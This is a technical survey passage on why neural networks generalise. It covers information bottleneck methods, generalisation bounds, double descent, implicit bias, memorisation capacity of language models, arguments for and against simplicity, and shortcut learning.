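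No update makes the objective worse, so its value converges, though it may not converge to the best value. For instance, if both codewords start with the same forecast, they stay identical at every β. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method*, Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026) derive a version of the algorithm for other measures of usefulness. They note that the problem is not convex and that finding the best code is not guaranteed.

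A greater obstacle is that the algorithm needs the probability of every target for every possible input. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) points out that this is intractable for a language model, because the algorithm would have to find the best encoding of all natural language for predicting the next token.

### The trouble with deterministic networks

A neural network can serve as the encoder, with T as the activity of one of its layers. But most networks are deterministic once trained, so the same input always produces the same activity, and I(X;T) is then not very informative. If a layer divides its input by 1,000, the activity covers a much smaller range, but multiplying its exact value by 1,000 recovers the input, so no information is lost.

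Goldfeld and Polyanskiy make this precise in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020). In deterministic networks with common activation functions such as tanh, I(X;T) is infinite if the inputs vary continuously. If there are n equally likely inputs, it is log n for almost any setting of the weights. With 50,000 images, that is 15.6 bits both before and after training. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for all negative inputs, can lose information, but I(X;T) is still not a useful measure of compression in general. Researchers who study whether networks compress information during training therefore round the activity into bins or add noise, and their results depend partly on how they do this.

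Amjad and Geiger raise a further objection in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018). Mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the codewords. The information bottleneck objective therefore doesn't favour representations that a simple decision rule can use, or ones that stay intact when the input changes slightly.

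The coefficient β can also fail to give gradual control over compression. In many classification problems each input has exactly one correct label, so Y is a function of X. The encoder can then make T equal to the label, and both I(X;T) and I(T;Y) equal H(Y). No representation can contain more information about Y than about X, so this code is optimal for every β above 1, while below 1 it is best to keep nothing. For ten equally common classes, the optimum jumps from 0 to 3.3 bits as β passes 1 and stays there. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) analyses this case and recommends a different objective for anyone who wants intermediate amounts of compression.

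### The variational bottleneck

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) made the idea trainable in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* by adding noise to the encoder. For each input, their network outputs a mean μ(x) and a width σ(x) for every number in the representation, and then draws

t = μ(x) + σ(x) × ε,

where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve. The noise blurs nearby values of μ together, so I(X;T) is now finite and depends on the weights. The distribution of ε does not depend on the weights, so gradient descent can adjust μ and σ as it would any other output.

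Two intractable quantities remain, and each gets a substitute. Computing I(X;T) requires the overall distribution of T, averaged over all inputs. Alemi and colleagues replace it with a fixed bell curve r(t), which can only make the information look larger than it is. Computing I(T;Y) requires the true probability of each target given T. They replace this with the output of a second network, the *decoder* q(y|t), whose log-loss can only be higher than the best possible. With β on prediction, the form *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) also uses, the loss is

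(1/n) Σᵢ [ KL(p(t|xᵢ) ‖ r(t)) − β E log q(yᵢ|t) ],

where E averages over the noise. Apart from a constant, this is an upper bound on the bottleneck objective whenever both use the same distribution of examples. Alemi and colleagues themselves put β on the KL term, so a large β in their paper means strong compression. Dividing the loss above by β turns it into the familiar form: log-loss on the training examples plus 1/β times a complexity term.

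The variational bottleneck uses the same KL term as Hinton and van Camp, but applies it to noisy activity instead of noisy weights. A network has only one set of weights, so the penalty per example in Hinton and van Camp's objective shrinks as the data grow. The variational bottleneck penalises the representation of every example, so for a fixed β the penalty per example doesn't shrink with more data. In an early test on handwritten digits, the method lowered the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%.

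### Why compression should help, and an encoder that cheats

The usual argument for a coarse code is that it leaves more data for each codeword. Suppose a forecaster has seen each of the four skies m times and estimates the chance of rain by counting. If the skies are kept separate, the expected squared error of the estimates is 0.15/m. Merging them in the good pairs doubles the data behind each estimate, which halves the variance, but it biases every forecast by 0.1. The expected squared error becomes 0.01 + 0.075/m. Because of this trade-off between bias and variance, merging is better when the forecaster has seen each sky seven times or fewer, and worse after that.

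The calculation assumes the forecaster already knew which skies to merge. If the forecaster picks the pairs using the same data, the choice can itself overfit.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues left this out when they conjectured in 2019 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap is at most

√((2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)) / 2n).

The argument for this view is that a representation with I(X;T) bits has roughly 2^I(X;T) distinguishable values, and the learner has to find out what to predict for each. Each bit removed would then halve the number of examples needed.

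Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues give a counterexample in which a task has two equally common labels, and the encoder outputs the correct label for every training input and 0 for any other input. The encoder's output, T, has only two values, so it can't hold more than 1 bit. On the training data T also determines the label, so it is an ideal solution to the bottleneck problem. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the conjecture implies a gap below 1%. But the encoder has only memorised the training labels, so on new inputs it always outputs 0 and is wrong half the time.

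*Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) describes a smooth encoder of this kind, which memorises using a narrow bump around each training input. The gap remains even if noise is added to the representation at prediction time, as in the variational bottleneck. Ruling out memorisation requires limiting how much the training set can influence the predictor.

Even with an encoder fixed in advance, low entropy is a weaker safeguard than conjectured. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues proved that a representation with few bits does limit the number of examples needed, but the limit can be very high. A representation can average 2 bits and still spread a small share of cases over a huge number of rare values, and the learner has to see each value in training to predict its target correctly. Reaching an error of 1% could take 2¹⁰⁰ examples.

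### Charging for the encoder

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) repaired the argument in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* They first took the case of an encoder that does not depend on the training set, such as one trained earlier on other data. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, they proved that the gap is at most about

√((I(X;T|Y) + 1) / n).

Here I(X;T|Y) equals I(X;T) − I(T;Y), the information T contains about the input beyond what it contains about the target. For the four skies it is 1.68 bits with separate codewords and 0.72 with the good pairs. Unlike I(X;T), it can fall to zero without losing information about the target. The bound also depends on it directly, rather than exponentially as in the conjecture, because the gap depends on the logarithm of the number of common codewords. The hidden factors still matter for small samples.

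For an encoder learned from the training set S, they added a second term:

gap ≲ √((I(X;T|Y) + I(encoder;S)) / n).

I(encoder;S) is the number of bits that the encoder reveals about its training set, S. It would be zero if training gave the same encoder for every possible S. The memorising encoder reveals which training inputs had the label 1, and if there are many possible inputs, that comes to more than one bit per training example. The ratio of I(encoder;S) to n therefore never becomes small, and the bound no longer guarantees a small gap.

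The proof follows the same plan as that of the description-length guarantee. Training is likely to produce one of roughly 2^I(encoder;S) encoders. The proof applies the result for fixed encoders to each of them, dividing the permitted probability of failure among them. This division adds I(encoder;S) to the bound.

One can apply the theorem at any layer, treating the network up to that layer as the encoder, and use the lowest resulting bound. Compared with an earlier layer, a later layer's representation contains no more information about the input, but its encoder contains at least as much information about the training set. Kawaguchi and colleagues stress that limiting this information is one way to control the generalisation gap, and that a network can generalise without doing so.

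### How far this joins the two views

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proved that a description length bounds the new term. If a parameter vector θ with finitely many digits determines the encoder, then

I(encoder;S) ≤ H(encoder) ≤ H(θ) ≤ average description length of θ.

An encoder contains at most as many bits of information about the training set as its entropy. The parameters determine the encoder, and different parameters may produce the same one, so the parameters have at least as much entropy as the encoder. Describing the parameters takes, on average, at least as many bits as their entropy. A network that generalises because its weights have a short description therefore also satisfies the part of the bottleneck bound that limits memorisation.

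The result does not cover I(X;T|Y), and a short description doesn't make that term small. A layer that copies its input has a short description, yet its representation keeps all the information in the input. The memorising encoder's representation holds only a single bit, even though its description grows with the number of examples. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), Achille and Soatto (2018) did bound the information in a representation by the information in the weights. Their argument relies on noise in the weights, which also makes the representation noisy, so it doesn't apply to a layer that copies its input exactly.

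The representation term is useful because it replaces a description of the layers above the encoder. The theorem allows any function from T to a prediction, however complicated, and accounts for those layers only through the information T retains. If the whole network is treated as the encoder, the representation term disappears and the bound depends on I(encoder;S) alone, much like the description-length guarantee. Including the representation term therefore improves the guarantee only if, at some layer, the information in T adds less to the bound than the remaining layers would.

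Yang and colleagues' inequality can also be very loose. As with the description-length guarantee, a large network's weights written out in full are far too long for the bound to be informative. The bound becomes useful only if the weights up to some layer have a much shorter code, or if someone can estimate I(encoder;S) another way.

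## The view that large networks need no explicit complexity penalty

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, so according to the textbook account it needs a penalty to keep it from memorising. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network with 1.65 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, though it did no better than guessing on new ones. When trained on the true labels with no penalty, the same network classified 86% of new images correctly.

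The networks fitted the random labels without any change to the training settings, and they could also fit images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks learned the remaining pattern and memorised the exceptions. They still fitted every label, and their accuracy on new images fell gradually as the share of random labels grew.

Classical learning theory has trouble with this because it guarantees a small generalisation gap only for families of models that cannot fit arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the theory cannot be saved by assuming that training reaches only a small, simple part of what the network could express, because a network limited in that way would have failed to fit the random labels. They also argue that if noise makes even the best possible classifier wrong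 on a share q of cases, a model with zero training error has a gap of at least q however much data it gets. No theorem can therefore promise it a small gap, even if its test error is close to the best possible.

Weight decay, an explicit complexity penalty, made little difference on CIFAR-10, changing test accuracy by −0.3 to +1.6 percentage points across several networks. It mattered more on the larger ImageNet collection, where it raised accuracy from 59.8% to 67.2% when used alone. Training on randomly altered copies of the pictures, which is not a complexity penalty, raised accuracy to 73.0%. Still, 59.8% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that penalties can help but are unlikely to be the main reason networks generalise.

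### Why the error peaks and then falls

In 2018 Belkin and colleagues reported that as a model grows, its test error can fall, rise to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit its training data, and then fall again. They named this *double descent*, and in 2019 Nakkiran and colleagues found it in modern deep networks. Wilson traces the effect back to at least 1989.

Linear regression shows the mechanism. The model multiplies each of p inputs by a weight and adds up the results, so each of the n training examples gives one equation in p unknown weights. When p < n, there is usually no exact solution, and the best fit averages out much of the noise in the labels. When p = n, there is exactly one solution, and it must reproduce the noise in every label. When p > n, there are infinitely many exact solutions, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest *norm*, meaning the smallest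 sum of squared weights.

To see why p = n is so bad, take one example with one input x, and suppose noise has shifted its label by e. To absorb the shift, the weight has to change by e/x, which is enormous if x happens to be close to zero, and predictions for ordinary inputs then go badly wrong. With p inputs, the smallest change that absorbs the shift has squared length

e² / (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_p²).

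The sum in the denominator grows with p and is rarely near zero, so extra inputs spread the same error over more weights. With many examples, problems arise when one example is nearly a linear combination of the others. Such an example has only a small component in a new direction, so fitting its noise requires a large change in the weights along that direction. This is almost inevitable when p is close to n.

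Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, gives approximate formulas for independent inputs that follow standard bell curves. If the noise has variance σ² and the true weights have squared length B, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is

σ² p/(n − p) when p < n,

σ² n/(p − n) + B(1 − n/p) when p > n.

The terms with σ² come from fitting noise. The other term comes from lost signal, because n examples determine the true weights in only n of the p directions and the smallest-norm solution is zero in the rest. The table uses n = 1,000, σ² = 0.25 and B = 1, with the true weights spread over all p inputs in every row. The last column adds a ridge penalty, with λ set to the noise variance divided by the mean squared true weight (Krogh and Hertz's rule).

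| Inputs p | Fitted noise | Lost signal | Error, no penalty | Error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 900 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 950 | 4.75 | 0 | 4.75 | 0.37 |
| 1,050 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 5.05 | 0.41 |
| 1,100 | 2.50 | 0.09 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Without a penalty, the error rises sharply around p = 1,000 and falls again beyond that point. With the best penalty, there is no peak. The peak therefore results from leaving the penalty out. The penalty matters least for models far beyond the threshold, where its critics say it is unnecessary.

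The same formulas imply that more data can make an unpenalised model worse. In Nakkiran's example, with 1,000 inputs and σ² = 0.01, increasing the training set from 900 to 990 examples raises the error from 0.19 to about 1.

In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained neural image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomised. Single networks had a sharp peak in test loss near the threshold width at which they could just fit the data. There was no pronounced peak when Cheng and Spiegel averaged predictions over an approximate Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior on the weights. With all the labels random, the Bayesian average had a test loss of 2.30 nats near the threshold, the same as assigning equal probability to all ten classes. The single networks averaged 8.66 nats because they were confidently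 wrong. The prior may not account for all of the improvement, since in the 20% case, averaging 32 or more ordinarily trained networks also removed the rise in classification error between two widths near the peak.

### Implicit bias and benign overfitting

Gradient descent can find the smallest-norm solution even when the objective has no term that favours it. Zhang and colleagues explain why for linear models. Each step changes the weights by a multiple of some training example's inputs, so weights that start at zero always remain a linear combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits all the labels. Any other exact solution has an extra component at right angles to every training example, which makes the weight vector longer without changing the predictions on the training data. Researchers use the term *implicit bias* for a preference that comes from the training procedure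 and isn't written into the objective.

A small norm is not enough for good predictions. In the bottom row of the table, the model has 10,000 equally important inputs and does little better than always predicting zero. Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2020 that linear regression can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well when the pattern depends on a few strong inputs and the model can fit the noise using a great many weak ones. They called this *benign overfitting*.

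The earlier problem of estimating a mean from four observations can serve as an example. The true mean is 1 and the observations have variance 4. A linear model has one input that always equals 1, so that input's weight w is the estimate of the mean. It also has 1,000 irrelevant inputs that vary at random with variance 0.004. These extra inputs let the model fit all four observations exactly, using w for part of each observation yᵢ and the irrelevant inputs for the remainder, yᵢ − w.

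With so many irrelevant inputs, their values for one observation are almost uncorrelated with their values for another. Absorbing the four remainders therefore takes weights with a total squared length of about Σ(yᵢ − w)² / (1,000 × 0.004), which is Σ(yᵢ − w)²/4. The smallest-norm solution minimises this plus w²:

¼ Σ(yᵢ − w)² + w².

The first term is the average squared error of w on the four observations, so this is exactly the two-term objective with λ = 1, even though nobody added a penalty.

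For a new observation, the irrelevant inputs take new random values, and they add only about 0.014 to the test loss. The model has a training loss of 0 and a test loss of about 4.51, compared with 4.5 for the penalised mean and 5 for the plain sample mean, which doesn't fit the data exactly. Bartlett and colleagues later described such solutions as the sum of a simple part that predicts and a "spiky" part that fits the noise.

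But how well this works depends on the data. The number and variance of the irrelevant inputs fixed λ at 1. That value works well when the true mean is 1 but, as before, would work badly if the true mean were 10.

Implicit bias is less well understood in other models. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a kernel method, which is a linear model on a much larger set of features, and got a test error of 1.2%. Adding a penalty did not reduce the error. Preprocessing the images halved it to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390, so the norm was a poor guide to which model would predict better.

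The bias doesn't have to come from gradient descent either. Wilson cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew network weights at random until they found a setting with low training loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Wilson's explanation is that, in a large network, the settings that fit the data and generalise occupy far more of the parameter space than those that fit the data but don't generalise. If so, the preference comes largely from the architecture, and an optimiser would miss the settings that generalise only if it were strongly biased against them.

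### The reply: parameters were the wrong thing to count

Wilson accepts these experiments but denies that they overturn anything. The mistake, in his view, was to think that a model has to be small to be simple. One can allow every solution and merely prefer some to others, which he calls a *soft inductive bias*. His main example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of x:

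loss = misfit + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. If the data lie on a straight line, the cheapest fit is a straight line, whatever the number of terms. If they don't, the polynomial uses higher powers as far as it needs them. A version with 150 terms fitted simple and complicated curves reasonably well and could also fit pure noise perfectly, just as Zhang's networks did.

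Wilson also compared polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 with a degree-15 polynomial that had this graded penalty. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two on three problems of different complexity, at every training set size. A standard textbook uses Bayesian model comparison to argue for polynomials of intermediate degree, but Wilson attributes that result to a prior that, unlike the graded penalty, treats all the coefficients alike.

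This reply keeps the idea of a complexity penalty, but it has to stop using the number of parameters as the measure of complexity. For double descent, Wilson uses *effective dimensionality*, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data determine the weights. In both a deep image classifier and a linear model, effective dimensionality rose as the model grew until it could fit its training data, then fell along with the test loss. The finite-description guarantee doesn't use the number of parameters to measure complexity either.

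Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that some double-descent curves come from plotting two different ways of adding parameters on one axis. They repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments with decision trees, boosting and linear regression. The tree experiment first adds parameters by giving a single tree more leaves. When the tree can't grow any further, the experiment adds parameters by averaging over more trees. Adding leaves lowers the error and then raises it, whereas adding trees only lowers it. The error therefore peaks where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move the peak or make it disappear by switching earlier.

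The switch is harder to see in linear regression because the method does not change. But once the number of inputs, p, exceeds the number of training examples, n, the smallest-norm solution still fits only n combinations of the inputs, and adding more inputs only improves those combinations.

Curth and colleagues then propose a measure that covers all three methods. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the *effective number of parameters* is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. A prediction that copies a single label scores n, and one that averages the k nearest examples scores n/k. Plotting test error against this measure gives the ordinary U-shape again. Past the threshold, adding raw parameters makes a model simpler by this measure. They did not study deep networks, so the argument for those depends on measures such as Wilson's.

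### How much a language model can memorise

Unlike these networks, large language models usually have far more training data than they could memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit on memorisation by training small models with the GPT-2 architecture on random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each string carries 704. Because the strings contain no pattern, a trained model can encode them in fewer bits only if it has memorised them.

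The total saving grew with the number of strings and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with a million weights could therefore hold about 5,100 strings. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the figure only from 3.5 to 3.8. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower figure, about 0.78 bits per weight, for random labels in another family of small transformers. Both the 3.6 and 0.78 figures are lower limits, since a model might store more with a better training procedure.

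Morris and colleagues trained models on real text and found that they began to generalise once the data exceeded their capacity. Test loss rose as the data set approached that capacity and fell quickly beyond it, which is double descent with the data set growing instead of the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each example separately has to save space by using what the examples have in common.

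At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. Such a model cannot come close to interpolating its data, so the experiments on benign overfitting are weak evidence about it. Its limited capacity already has some of the effect of a complexity penalty, much as textbooks say.

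Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, dispute the idea that models memorise first and generalise only when they run out of capacity. They trained small transformers on six-token strings from an artificial grammar. A model that knew the grammar perfectly but had memorised nothing would need 20.9 bits per string to encode them. Early in training, the code lengths for training and held-out strings fell together towards that figure. Later, the two larger models needed fewer bits than that for the training strings, which only memorisation can explain, and more bits for the held-out ones.

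The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues compared data sets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed each model through its training. In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) also found that memorising and generalising are hard to separate. Their models memorised different parts of a mixed data set in bursts, apparently as they learned the patterns in each part. But Wang's largest model is a problem for the view that size and training are enough. It had learned the grammar early on, and a million further training steps made it much worse on new strings.

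### Is an implicit preference still a second term?

Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish regularisation from the implicit bias of a network that interpolates. Regularisation gives up some fit to the training data in return for simplicity, whereas implicit bias is a preference only among models that fit the data perfectly, so it gives up no fit. By that standard, Zhang's unpenalised networks, whose objective had a single term, involved no trade-off.

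In linear regression, choosing among perfect fits hardly differs from applying an explicit penalty. Krogh and Hertz found that even a tiny λ selects the smallest-norm solution, so the choice amounts to a trade-off with a vanishingly small penalty. In the example with four observations, the predictive part of the model gave up exactly as much fit as it would have under an explicit penalty of λ = 1. The irrelevant inputs hid this loss by fitting the remaining error.

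For deep networks, nobody has identified the second term so precisely. Zhang and colleagues wrote that no one had yet found a formal measure under which these enormous models are simple. Wilson proposes *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the model. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this, like any description length, depends on the chosen code, and that the guarantees are strong only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in that code. Wilson argues that real-world data favour short programs, but that is a claim about the world that the theorem can't prove. Sterkenburg and colleagues also remark that his bound closely resembles a classical method for trading fit against complexity, so he may be describing regularisation after all.

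An engineer can tune λ, the strength of an explicit penalty, by checking the error on held-out data. The architecture, initial weights and optimiser determine the strength of an implicit preference, which can be as badly matched to the data as λ = 1 was to a mean of 10.

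## The view that simplicity is the wrong thing to reward

Supporters of explicit penalties and supporters of implicit bias mostly agree that, among models that fit the data, a simpler one is more likely to generalise. They disagree about how to measure simplicity and whether a learner needs a separate penalty for complexity. Other critics reject the preference for simplicity itself. They argue that it depends on an arbitrary choice of language, that a rule should be permissive rather than short, that short rules are often shortcuts, or that compression discards information needed for later tasks.

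### Simple in which language?

A hypothesis can be short in one description language and long in another. The usual reply, which *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) sets out, is that switching languages changes a description's length by at most a constant. Any program in one general-purpose language can run in another with a translator in front of it, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the hypothesis. But the constant can be large. If two hypotheses take 100 and 200 bits in one language and the translator takes 1,000 bits, the second hypothesis may be the shorter one in another language.

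*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that favours short programs when it predicts its environment. AIXI is optimal only if one measures its performance with the same reference machine that it uses to measure program length. More familiar measures of simplicity have similar problems. How wiggly a curve looks depends on the coordinates, and the number of parameters depends on how one writes the formula. The functions sin(αx) have only one parameter, yet by choosing α one can reproduce any labelling of arbitrarily many suitably placed points.

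Suppose a machine accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 10 and rejects the rest. A learner finds that it accepts 2 and 4 and rejects 3. The machine could accept or reject each of the other seven numbers, so 2⁷ = 128 possible machines fit these results. If all 128 are equally likely, every way of predicting the untested numbers is right half the time on average, so the rule "even numbers" has no advantage. The *no free lunch* theorems generalise this. When there are infinitely many possible inputs, no fixed number of examples is enough for a learner to guarantee a result close to the best possible classifier for every source of examples.

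In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) accepts this and looks for a defence of simplicity that doesn't depend on the language. In this account, simplicity is a property of a whole class of rules. The *VC dimension* of a class (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of points that its rules can label in every possible way, and rewriting the rules doesn't change it. If the VC dimension is finite, then with enough examples the training error of every rule in the class is probably close to its true error, a guarantee that doesn't hold if the dimension is infinite. Anyone who wants this guarantee therefore has to start from a simple class, even if the world is complicated.

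The generalisation guarantee that comes from a low VC dimension does not favour short rules over long ones. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* discusses an "Anti-Occam" algorithm by the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, which considers only a limited number of the most complex hypotheses. This small class also has a low VC dimension, so it gets the same kind of guarantee as a small class of simple hypotheses.

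A sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), deals with the trade-off between fit and simplicity. The learner arranges many classes in a sequence, such as straight lines, then parabolas, and so on. It gives class k a weight w(k), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and minimises

training error + c √((VC(k) + log(1/w(k)) + log(1/δ)) / n),

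where n is the number of examples, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and c is a constant. This is a two-term objective with a proven guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the sequence and the weights, which the theory cannot choose. Giving lines a class of their own strengthens the guarantee if the best rule is a line and weakens it if the best rule is a curve. Sterkenburg notes that any other way of dividing up the rules would come with guarantees of its own.

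Mathematics alone gives no reason to prefer rules that look simple to us. But a learner has to prefer something, and choosing a description language is a way to state what one expects. Wilson and others reply that real data has structure, so some description languages suit it much better than others.

An experiment with *recursive language models* shows how much a suitable choice can help. A language model usually writes its reasoning as one long text, called a *chain of thought*, in which each new word can depend on everything before it. A recursive model starts a new text for each subproblem, solves it there, and passes back only the answer. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in both ways on expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with arithmetic modulo 10. Both kinds of model learned from the same worked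 solutions, none longer than 595 tokens. The table shows how often each kind got the final answer right on new expressions.

| Length of solution, relative to the training limit | Recursive | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

On longer problems, the chain-of-thought model soon did no better than guessing among ten digits. It could have represented the right rule, since Yang, Li and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought transformer can imitate a recursive one with only a constant factor more parameters. That is why the two did equally well on problems like those in training. Restricting the input amounts to choosing a different description language, one that cannot express rules that depend on the surrounding text. The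 short rule that remains also works on longer problems, because these mostly consist of familiar subproblems. Accuracy fell in the last row, where some subproblems were themselves longer than any in training. But the researchers knew in advance that the expressions break up into independent parts, and for most real data nobody knows the structure so exactly.

### Preferring the rule that permits the most

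Bennett proposes rewarding *weakness*, a measure of how much a rule permits, instead of brevity. A *statement* is a set of facts, and its *extension* is the set of all possible statements that include them. The weakness of a statement is the size of its extension, whereas its simplicity depends on how few facts it contains. A *policy* is a statement that limits how a learner may complete an input, and is correct for a task if it permits exactly the correct completions. Among the policies correct for the examples, Bennett would choose the weakest, on the principle that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

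In the number machine example, "even numbers" and "anything except 3" both fit the three tests. If we simplify by counting the numbers each rule accepts, their weaknesses are 5 and 9 respectively. A language with a word for "even" might make the first rule shorter, but Bennett's criterion favours the second.

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, supported this with proofs and an experiment on binary arithmetic. For the proofs, Bennett assumed that all tasks are equally likely, and concluded that no criterion needs fewer examples than weakness does. In the experiment, weak policies outperformed simple ones by 110–500%, according to the 2024 paper.

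If all tasks are equally likely, however, the tested numbers give no information about the untested ones, so it is odd that any criterion should help. In the example, the weaker rule does better only if wrongly accepting a number doesn't count as a failure. "Anything except 3" never rejects an untested number that the machine accepts, whichever of the 128 machines it is. "Even numbers" avoids that mistake only for the 8 machines that reject 1, 5, 7 and 9. But if a rule has to match the machine exactly, as Bennett's definition of a correct policy requires, each rule is right for just one of the 128 machines.

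Weakness also depends on how the rules are described. If we write the same two rules as lists that mark every number "accept" or "reject", each list permits ten pairs of a number and an answer, so the rules are equally weak. The experiment is better evidence for weakness than the proofs are, since arithmetic has structure that a learner can discover. But arithmetic is very regular, and the result may not carry over to noisy data.

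Bennett accepts that simpler models tend to generalise in practice and proposes an explanation. In a language with a word for every possible fact, we could write every constraint in a single word, so length would be uninformative. Real vocabularies are limited, and a process that favours versatility, such as natural selection, would give short forms to weak constraints because they are useful in more situations. Short rules would then generalise well, but their shortness would not be the cause. Supporters of simplicity can reply that choosing the short rule is a good strategy in a language that developed this way.

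### Short rules that fail elsewhere

When a shortcut fits the training data and is shorter than the intended rule, a learner that minimises length will choose the shortcut. In 2020 Shah and colleagues reported that neural networks could rely entirely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore more complex features that predicted the label equally well. The same year, Geirhos and colleagues described a wide range of similar failures as *shortcut learning*.

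Yang, Li and colleagues give a minimal example. The intended rule accepts a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If the training set contains every string of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings fits all the examples and may be shorter than one that compares the blocks, but it rejects 000111. More varied training data would help, because each longer valid string would add to the list, while the intended rule would stay the same length and eventually become the shorter of the two.

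They also prove that an unusually short rule is sometimes a bad sign. Suppose the correct answer to a subproblem depends only on the subproblem, but the learner has found a rule for full chains of thought that is shorter than any rule that fits the examples using the subproblems alone. Then the learner's rule gets at least one training subproblem wrong when that subproblem appears without the surrounding text. If it got them all right, it would fit the examples using the subproblems alone, which contradicts the assumption that every such rule is longer.

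Yang, Li and colleagues tested whether their chain-of-thought models had learned shortcuts by planting six in the training data. In one, a value from deep inside the computation always equalled the final answer during training. On test problems where the two differed, the chain-of-thought model gave the planted value 92.7% of the time and the right answer 7.0%. The recursive model, which had no access to that value when it produced the final answer, was right 87.3% of the time. Across all six shortcuts, the chain-of-thought models' accuracy fell from at least 99.7% on problems like those in training to between 0.3% and 14.7% when the shortcut no longer worked. The recursive models' accuracy stayed between 86.0% and 99.7%.

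The two kinds of model had the same architecture and differed only in the input available to them. A preference for short rules therefore did little harm once the shortcut was unavailable. Removing a shortcut is harder when nobody knows which parts of the input are irrelevant. With the insect classifier, for example, someone would first have to notice that it relied on foliage.

### What later tasks need

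A representation that keeps only what one task requires may lack information that the next task needs. Whitefield and Summerfield (2025), in *The Effect of Representational Compression on Flexibility Across Learning*, tested this with an *extra-dimensional shift*, in which a feature that was irrelevant at first, such as colour, later becomes the one that matters. They varied how long people and neural networks trained before the change. Both were less flexible after longer training. The networks' internal activity suggested that more compressed representations needed more reorganisation.

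Longer training affects other things besides compression, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. There is more direct evidence from training the networks to reconstruct their input as well. Their representations then kept more dimensions, and the networks lost less flexibility. This supports the explanation for networks, but not necessarily for people.

*Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) derives a related trade-off mathematically. A model stores two items and then receives a third, the *probe*. In the generalisation test, the model must pick the stored item closer to the probe. In the identification test, the probe is a copy of one stored item, and the model must pick that item. In the simplest version, the model can detect only whether two items lie within some distance ε of each other. If just one stored item is within ε of the probe, the model picks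 it, and otherwise it guesses.

Let b be the probability that a random item lies within ε of the probe, and suppose that b is the same everywhere. In the generalisation test, exactly one stored item is within range with probability 2b(1 − b), and it is always the closer one. The model guesses in all other cases, so its chance of being right is

generalisation = ½ + b − b².

In the identification test, the copy is always within range, and the other item is too with probability b, in which case the model is wrong half the time:

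identification = 1 − b/2.

At b = 0, the model identifies items perfectly but generalises no better than chance. At b = ½, it scores 75% on both tests, which is the best possible score for generalisation. As b increases further, both scores fall. Identification also gets harder with more items, and at b = ½ the model has only about a 20% chance of identifying the right one among ten. The researchers report the same limits in a small network trained for the purpose, an image network and large vision-language models.

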